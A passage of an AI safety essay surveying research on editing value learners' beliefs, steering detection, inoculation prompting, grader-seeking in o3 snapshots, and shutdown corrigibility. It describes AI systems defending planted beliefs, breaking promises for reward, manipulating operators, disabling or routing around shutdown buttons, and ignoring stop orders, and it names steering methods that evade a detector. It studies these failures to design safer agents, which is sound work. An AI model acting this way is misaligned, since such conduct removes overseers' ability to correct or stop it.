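To discount an edit, an agent has to know which belief the edit changed and that the change didn't come from evidence. Language models seem to detect injected concepts without knowing much of this. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues from tests on two much larger models that they detect an anomaly without reliably identifying its cause. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model is a partial exception. It could pick some of the injected concepts from a list, though it never identified "cats" or "bread". It detected injections about equally well when the researchers falsely told it that they had retrained its weights, so it apparently couldn't tell what kind of change they had made.

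Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can distinguish an injected concept from one suggested by the prompt. They added trials that pushed a model towards a concept through the prompt alone. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models probably detect that their state is unusual, but not that somebody has altered it. An agent with this limitation couldn't discard an edit and keep the evidence, because it couldn't tell them apart.

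The evidence a model uses to tell its own thoughts from alterations can also mislead it. In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply as if Claude had written it. When asked about the word, Claude usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional and gave a reason for it. The injection in effect falsified the evidence Claude used to judge where the word had come from.

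### Whether noticing undoes the effect

Models sometimes recover from steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain ordinary things while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probabilities, but steering made it write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Its second attempt was mostly about probability, with a stray reference to a law of optics.

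Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. The 70B model never restarted in this way without steering. When McKenzie and colleagues told it to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself going off topic, that rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%.

This looks more like contrary evidence than undermining, because the model could read what it had written and detect that it didn't answer the question. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the same kind of off-topic opening, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. So the steering seems to have interfered with the correction as well as causing the error. But reading its own text doesn't fully explain the steered model's behavior, since it stayed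 on topic better after correcting itself than after the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether a model that can detect steering can also resist it. They steered models towards specific wrong answers to 150 factual questions. Training a model to detect steering made steering more effective in all five models they tested. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate at which steering produced the wrong answer rose from 14% to 40%, and in Qwen 2.5 32B, the best detector, it rose from 21% to 35%.

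This result shows that being able to report an intervention doesn't by itself remove its effect, but it is weak evidence that knowing about an intervention makes the effect worse. Strong steering often made the untrained models produce gibberish, which doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer. The extra training also weakened the models in general. One complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%. The training also rewarded models for reporting an injection, not for correcting their answers. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the part of the network that produces the report doesn't feed back into the part that produces the answer.

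The detector worked when the steering vector pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but it missed almost all vectors built by some other methods. Someone could easily steer the model unnoticed by using one of those methods.

#### What happens when a user objects

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports the closest experiment to telling an agent about its edit. The researchers altered the models' internal representation of a plain request for a haiku so that it seemed to include an instruction the user never gave, such as to write only in French. The models treated the instruction as part of the request.

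The models then continued to treat their instructions as real when people questioned them. When warned in English that something was wrong, the model with the French instruction concluded that the warning was in French and kept responding in French. When users asked whether this was really what they had requested, models insisted that it was. One claimed to have followed an instruction to write a haiku and then a sonnet. After another challenge, the model with the French instruction switched back to English, but its written reasoning still treated the instruction as real.

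In the A/B example, an agent with a reversed rule interprets the overseer's protest as approval. Similarly, in the French case, the planted belief changed how the model interpreted the warning against it. But "something is off" is much vaguer than "somebody altered your memory of this request", and a model might respond differently to the more specific warning. A fair comparison would use a model that had read a forged instruction in its prompt and then received the same warning.

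In most steering experiments, the researchers keep adding the vector while the model answers. An agent whose stored probability was changed earlier only has to work out the right number, but a steered model would have to counteract a vector that is still being added. Its failure to recover may therefore show that it can't do this, not that it still treats the result as reliable. Injecting a concept early and then removing it, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did, would be a better basis for a test of undermining.

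### Changing what later examples teach

Steering affects a model only while someone is applying it. Training changes the network's weights, and an earlier change to them can alter what the model learns from later examples, much as editing an agent's prior alters what it learns from later evidence.

In inoculation prompting, developers who have to train a model on examples of bad behaviour add an instruction to behave that way. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models learned from examples of insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in ways unrelated to code. When the examples came with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models very rarely behaved badly under ordinary conditions.

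One explanation is that the instruction changes the examples' likelihood ratio. Without it, insecure code is evidence that the model should be malicious in general. But even a well-meaning assistant would write the same code if instructed to, so adding the instruction makes the examples weak evidence about how to behave without the instruction. This is like flattening the rule for protests so that they no longer favour either objective. The instruction is part of the training text, so nobody has to edit the network directly.

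The models had still learned the bad behaviour. Telling them "You are evil" easily brought it back, and telling them that they wrote insecure code, or even secure code, did so to some degree. The training had apparently tied the behaviour to certain cues, some of them broader than the original instruction.

#### Documents about values before the examples

Before giving a model any examples, developers can also train it on a large collection of documents that describe the values it should have. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, whose rules for sharing out work never mention cost. Another described clerks who maximise profit. They trained copies of the same model on one set or the other, then trained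 every copy on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximising profit always meant choosing the same crew.

The researchers then gave the models cases where the two motives led to different choices. The model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The examples fitted both motives equally well, so the likelihood ratio between the motives was 1. The earlier documents therefore determined which motive each model learned, as an edited prior would.

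Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Afterwards, the charter model followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. Changing the share of such examples generally had a larger effect than even large changes in the number of documents.

The documents have roughly the effect that theory predicts for an edit to the weights on two objectives. They determine the outcome until the model gets evidence that distinguishes the objectives, and after that the evidence determines it. The 164 examples changed the charter model's odds by a factor of about 60. But these odds are based on rates of choosing a crew, not probabilities of an objective, and the training procedure doesn't carry out Bayes' rule.

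The 164 contrary examples changed the charter model's choices but not what it said about its values, which fits the simple picture less well. In ordinary conversation, it recalled and endorsed the charter about as much as the charter model without the examples. A similar gap appeared when Baines and colleagues replaced the examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewards for good results. Models that wrote out their reasoning first sometimes quoted the charter word for word, then picked the cheaper crew anyway. Testing the documents' effect by asking the models about their values would have missed the change in their choices.

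The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the examples never showed. When the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, a model that had read about all seven followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't read about the charter. In a second model, the rates were closer, at 37% and 26%. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in a simple, artificial task. Baines and colleagues also expect that leading AI companies have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

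### Beliefs about what the grader wants

Training on documents can also change a model's beliefs about other parties. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores the model's work. A model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. These behaviors look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on different documents. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a long run of reinforcement learning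 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Snapshot of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the earlier snapshot and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the later one. The later model often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader would reward.

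Højmark and colleagues say they trained these beliefs in instead of stating them in the prompt because the beliefs were false and often implausible, so a model that read them in its prompt would probably not believe them. A capable model might also recognise the statement as a test and do what it thought the testers wanted, as models did in some trials that stated the preferences openly. The researchers were relying on the difference between evidence, which a model can doubt, and a belief put there by training. The experiment shows that trained-in beliefs can strongly affect behaviour, but not that a model would keep them after learning how it got them.

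It also shows that the same belief can have very different effects. The documents gave both snapshots the same information about what the grader and the developers wanted, but reinforcement learning had changed whose wishes the model acted on. In a value learner, this would be closer to a change in the rule η, which determines what the facts imply about the objective, than to a change in beliefs about the facts.

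To check whether the later snapshot was simply more responsive to documents in general, Højmark and colleagues also used documents that set other parties against each other, with no grader involved. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the effect of the documents about the grader tended to grow during training, while the effect of the others stayed about the same. The size of the trend varied between tests. They also compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other people had trained to cheat on its tests for reward. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

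## Where to intervene when a learned objective is wrong

Correcting the later o3 snapshot's beliefs about its grader would not have changed its tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. A value learner can also go wrong in several places, and fixing one may have no effect on the others.

If the agent's list of possible objectives includes the true one and its rule for interpreting evidence is sound, people only need to supply evidence, and more evidence can reverse any mistake they make.

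If the true objective is missing from the agent's list of candidates, somebody has to add it. Designers can make such an omission less likely by starting with a longer list. Earlier studies of assistance games, the family of models that includes CIRL, used around ten candidate objectives, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses about 10⁴⁰⁰. An agent can still learn the true objective from evidence when the list is that long. If every objective starts out equally likely, and each report is nine times as likely under the true one as under any rival, about 420 reports are enough to make the true one more likely than all the others together.

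If the interpretation rule is wrong, someone has to correct it, and the agent should then reinterpret what it has already seen. The agent with the reversed rule reached 0.9999 for B after ten honest protests. If an engineer corrects the rule but leaves the weights unchanged, it takes ten more protests just to bring B back to 0.2. An agent that kept a record of the first ten can instead reinterpret them under the corrected rule, which immediately lowers B to about 4 in a million. Lang and Forré's work implies that the record may be worth keeping even if people misunderstood what they saw.

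### A sign error that no order can fix

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a series of small games to show how a programming error can make a value learner ignore people. A human knows whether a number θ is 0 or 1, and the robot thinks each is equally likely. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which earns 2 if θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1. The human tells the robot which action to take. In 90% of games the robot has the correct reward function, but in the other 10% a sign error changes the risky action's reward to 2 + 52θ.

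The faulty robot assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. Its probabilities for θ are correct, and learning θ perfectly would not improve its behavior. In effect, its list contains objectives on which the risky action earns 2 or 54, but none on which it loses 50.

The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, and these losses lower the average by 2.5. No game can earn more than 2, so the average is negative whatever strategy the human follows.

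Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started on the risky action. This doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. But if the programmers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the human can do better by always ordering the safe action, then ordering a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one anyway. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

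The next game gives the robot a route to the risky outcome that avoids the point where the human can stop it. The faulty robot takes this route and the average is negative again. Carey tries several ways to remove its reason for doing so:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly, so it earns nothing for the human.
- A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing works if the detour costs it even a little. If the detour gains it anything, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it takes the detour.
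- Keeping the robot exactly indifferent leaves its choice undefined. If it settles ties by doing what the human says, it will defer almost everywhere, and there was little point in making it autonomous.

Carey chose the numbers to make the failures obvious, not to estimate how often programmers make such mistakes. But a wrong prior would cause the same failures, and a shutdown button is mainly needed when something else has already failed. Carey therefore wants a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the prior or the reward function is badly wrong. The rest of the system must have no incentive to disable the module and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks this is feasible but doesn't provide a design.

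### Finding the faulty part

People can choose a repair more easily if they know what is wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should obey at first and check whether it can make sense of its orders. In the paper's setting, a human gives orders that are usually good but sometimes mistaken. A robot with an accurate model of the human can do better than one that always obeys, because it can overrule the mistakes. A robot whose model leaves out a feature the human cares about disobeys too often, and may do worse than one that always obeys. Irrelevant features make the robot more obedient, but it still reaches the best possible performance in the end, so it is safer to include too many features than too few.

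The check uses a robot that ignores its prior and adopts whichever objective best explains its orders. After a single order, this robot will agree with the human if some objective on its list makes the ordered action the best choice. Sometimes no objective does, as when three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on each of the two features the robot knows about. No weighting of those features makes the middle action the single best choice, so a human who orders it has either made a mistake or cares about something else.

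The robot obeys its first ten orders and counts how many it would have agreed with. If the count is nearly all of them, it begins to use its own judgement; otherwise it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

Another advantage of ignoring the prior is that misjudging how often the human errs doesn't change the robot's choices, as long as the errors follow the assumed pattern. The misjudgment only rescales the objective the robot infers. It may change the choices of a robot that uses a prior, because the assumed error rate determines how heavily that robot weighs the human's orders against the prior.

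Carey objects that the check relies on the robot's own description of what the human does. Suppose the human always orders a good action, but the robot's model of the world doesn't distinguish that action from a harmful one. The robot predicts every order correctly and passes the check, then performs the harmful action indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the robot permanently ignores shutdown orders while still passing the check.

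The agent with the reversed rule for protests could also pass a prediction test, because its forecasts soon match the unedited agent's. Prediction tests are therefore better for finding a missing objective than for finding a wrong interpretation rule.

#### When nothing on the list fits

An agent's probabilities can look quite normal even when the right objective is missing from its options. Suppose people want C, but the agent considers only A and B. It assumes the overseer protests against 75% of plans for the wrong objective and 25% of plans for the right one. It proposes ten plans for A and ten for B, and the overseer protests against eight of each. The two sets of protests cancel, so the probability of B stays at 0.2. Yet the overseer's responses are 729 times as likely if both objectives are wrong as they are if either A or B is right.

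*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives a robot a way to detect when its list of possible objectives lacks what a person cares about. The robot's model of human behaviour includes a number, β, that measures how closely people's actions follow a given objective. When β is zero, the model treats people's actions as random. Designers usually fix β in advance, but this robot estimates it together with the objective. If β is low for every objective on the list, the robot concludes that the person's objective is probably missing.

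Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the correct objective with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot could not represent, its confidence was low for every objective. But when they did this from a different starting position, some of their movements also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were trying to avoid the laptop.

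Another twelve people corrected the arm by pushing it while it worked. When they wanted something the robot couldn't represent, a robot that estimated β came closer to the behaviour they wanted than one that learned from every push. Estimating β kept the robot from learning something false, but the robot still didn't find out what they wanted. When the robot could represent what they wanted, the two did about equally well. Participants reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, but didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task.

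This method also can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of people. In the example with twenty plans, the overseer may want C, or may protest against most plans whatever they are for. A longer list of objectives makes the problem harder, because the robot is more likely to find one that explains any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues think the remedy is a large and varied set of human input, which no wrong objective could fully explain.

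How a robot responds to a poor fit matters as much as detecting it. Milli and colleagues' robot goes back to obeying. The arm in the second study gave less weight to pushes it couldn't explain, although Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot could stop and ask. An agent with a wrong objective will keep pursuing it if it discounts people's corrections, so obeying or asking seems much safer.

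### Constraints outside the learned objective

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what a shutdown mechanism would have to achieve to keep people safe. They call an agent **shutdown instructable** if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the human asks, including in situations where the human wouldn't normally ask.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever the information they have implies that shutting down would be better for them than letting it continue.
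- Caution: shutting the agent down would leave the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of utility, which they set at zero.

The last condition prevents an agent from making itself so indispensable that nobody dares to switch it off. Together, the three conditions guarantee that the agent's expected value to the human is never negative. Whenever shutting down would be better than continuing, the human asks for it and the agent obeys. The agent is therefore worth at least as much as an immediate shutdown, and caution ensures that an immediate shutdown is worth at least zero.

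An agent can also shut down at the right times without following orders. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. This serves the user's present wishes. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot is worth −1 to them, while shutting it down is worth 0. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent has both obedience and vigilance if and only if it remains at least as good as shutdown under every change in the human's values and behaviour that doesn't reduce their vigilance.

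Another example shows how an outside constraint can protect people from a wrong interpretation rule. An operator has one of three equally likely preferences and reports it to the agent, which can manipulate the operator first. After manipulation, one kind of operator always shifts the report by one option, while another kind still reports accurately. A CIRL agent that expects the first kind chooses to manipulate the operator and correct for the shift. If the operator is the second kind, this correction turns accurate reports into wrong ones, and the agent's expected value is −2/3. An agent that does not manipulate the operator and follows the report gets 2/3 with either kind.

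#### How to build such an agent

Carey and Everitt find that earlier proposals meet their conditions only under strong assumptions. A CIRL agent will shut down when it should if it knows the human's values and what the human has observed, it can control its own shutdown, and the human never asks for shutdown needlessly. Another proposal has the agent plan as though it couldn't influence whether people ask for shutdown. This removes its reason to prevent the request, but the agent may still mislead people as a side effect. In one example, such an agent obeys every shutdown request but manipulates the operator into sometimes failing to make one, and its expected value is −1/4.

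Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm in which the agent maximises an arbitrary reward, subject to the three conditions. It always works if any suitable behaviour exists. But vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could have the agent maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt accept that this makes the algorithm unsatisfactory as it stands. They suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans and to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

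Obedience is the easiest of the three conditions to impose without knowing people's values, so it is the best fit for Carey's small module. Somebody still has to define shutdown, though. Switching the agent off may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and may achieve very little if it has handed its work to other agents.

#### Rewarding the agent for accepting updates

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to remove the agent's reason to avoid being changed. Hudson lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, then changes its reward so that it prefers not to refuse.

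With each action, the agent also chooses whether to accept updates to its goal. Whichever it chooses, its reward for the action is the total it predicts it would earn under the original goal if it refused updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. The agent maximizes only its immediate reward, so later changes to its goal don't affect its choice.

Suppose a task is worth 10 to the agent, unplugging its off switch subtracts 1, people are certain to send a stop request, and the bonus is 0.5.

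| What the agent does | Value under the original goal | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone and refuses to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves the switch alone and agrees to stop | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplugs the switch and would refuse to stop | 9 | 9 |
| Unplugs the switch but would agree to stop | 9 | 9.5 |

With its original goal, the agent refuses to stop. After the change, it leaves the switch alone and agrees to stop. Because it can refuse without penalty, it never finds it worthwhile to accept the penalty for unplugging the switch.

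Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't include preserving itself, and that the agent performs as well as before until someone sends an update. The second result also assumes that the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions. Interfering with the update channel must have some downside for the agent, and designers have to specify which channels are legitimate. An extension covers agents that the first agent creates, but it requires the designers to recognise when an action creates one.

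In one of Hudson's two experiments, small neural networks had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time, but they could first press a button to disable it. Agents with the changed reward accepted the shutdown in 89% to 92% of runs, close to the highest possible rate. Every other kind of agent accepted it in less than 10% of runs. Agents that Hudson had hard-coded to accept shutdown disabled the tile in 63% to 80% of runs, much as Carey's robot took the detour.

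In the other experiment, agents picked fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit under supervision could trigger an update to their goal. Hard-coded agents mostly avoided the supervised fruit. A large reward for being updated worked about as well as Hudson's method where fruit was plentiful, but agents given this reward often ignored a ripe fruit next to them to get updated.

The experiments used simple grid worlds, and Hudson hasn't yet shown that the method works in large language models. The method also covers only obedience, so people still have to notice that something is wrong and send a better goal, and the agent may do permanent damage before they do. The agent will accept an update just as readily from an impostor who gains access to the legitimate channel.

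### Choosing where to intervene

The table compares the four places where people can intervene. In it, editing the weights means changing them while keeping every objective's weight above zero. Deleting an objective is closer to rewriting the rule, because only another edit can undo it.

| Intervention | How long it lasts | How people can correct it later | Agent's reason to resist | Harm if the intervener is mistaken |
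|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Until other evidence outweighs it | More evidence, or news that the source was unreliable | Usually little, though it may act without asking | Usually limited |
| Weights | The same, or permanently if no behaviour separates the objectives | More evidence, or another edit | Strongest if it must act soon | Bad decisions until evidence arrives |
| Interpretation rule | Until somebody edits it again | Another edit | Strong if it trusts its present rule | Severe, and further evidence may make it worse |
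| Outside constraint | As long as the agent can't get round it | Changing or removing the constraint | Strong by default, little with Hudson's reward | Lost work, or worse if stopping is dangerous |

New evidence is the best choice whenever it can correct the fault, because it is the easiest to reverse. But overseers don't always get the chance to supply it. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant writes code to delete files. Only the user knows which of two operating systems is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old-style or new-style. Old-style code gains 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one. New-style code loses 5 on the old system and gains 5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the best average result is 1. If it runs old-style code immediately and asks only about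 new-style code, the average is 1.75. An assistant with a good prior may therefore act before anyone can object, and so may one that expects to learn all it needs without deferring.

Editing the weights makes sense when the agent has to act before enough evidence can arrive, but it helps little if the agent can wait.

Replacing a wrong interpretation rule is the most dangerous repair. People can reduce the risk by testing the new rule on cases where the overseer has explained separately what they wanted, since behaviour alone may fit the old rule equally well. The constraint lets them stop the agent while they do this. In Carey's game, stopping a robot that would have done well forfeits 2, while letting it finish may lose 50. An overseer who sees it start on the risky action should therefore stop it if the chance of that loss is above about 4%, even without knowing what caused the fault.

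### Recording who made an edit

Whoever edits an agent also has to decide whether to record who made the edit and why. The main reason to record this is that the agent can then discount an impostor's edit, which a language model often couldn't identify by itself.

The people working with the agent need to know about the edit too. Models of assistance, including the one in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), commonly assume that both the human and the robot know the robot's prior. This lets the human work out what the robot believes and decide what to show it. Suppose an overseer wants to get B below 0.1 and doesn't know that somebody has raised it from 0.2 to 0.69. The overseer stops after one protest, thinking B is at 0.08 when it is at 0.43.

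The main argument against giving the agent a record is that the agent can then discount good edits too. Suppose the engineer was right about B, but an attacker convinces the agent that the engineer was an impostor. The agent drops the factor of nine and returns to 0.2. Without the record, it would have kept the correction.

Which risk matters more depends on how well the agent judges its editors. Suppose 1 edit in 20 is malicious and an agent with a record discounts 90% of the malicious edits. If a malicious edit does as much harm as a good edit does good, the record is worth having only if the agent wrongly discounts fewer than about 5% of good edits. If a malicious edit does ten times as much harm, that limit rises to about 47%.

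When an edit changes the weights, giving the agent the record of that edit is usually reasonable, because later evidence can correct the agent if it wrongly discounts a good edit or wrongly keeps a bad one. Sharing the record is riskier when the edit repairs the interpretation rule, because an agent that interprets instructions backwards may also misjudge the note explaining why somebody corrected it.

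For these repairs, people could keep the record outside the agent, together with the old rule and the original observations. They could then undo a bad repair, and the agent couldn't reject a good one. But the agent would also have no defence against a malicious insider, so several people should have to approve each repair.
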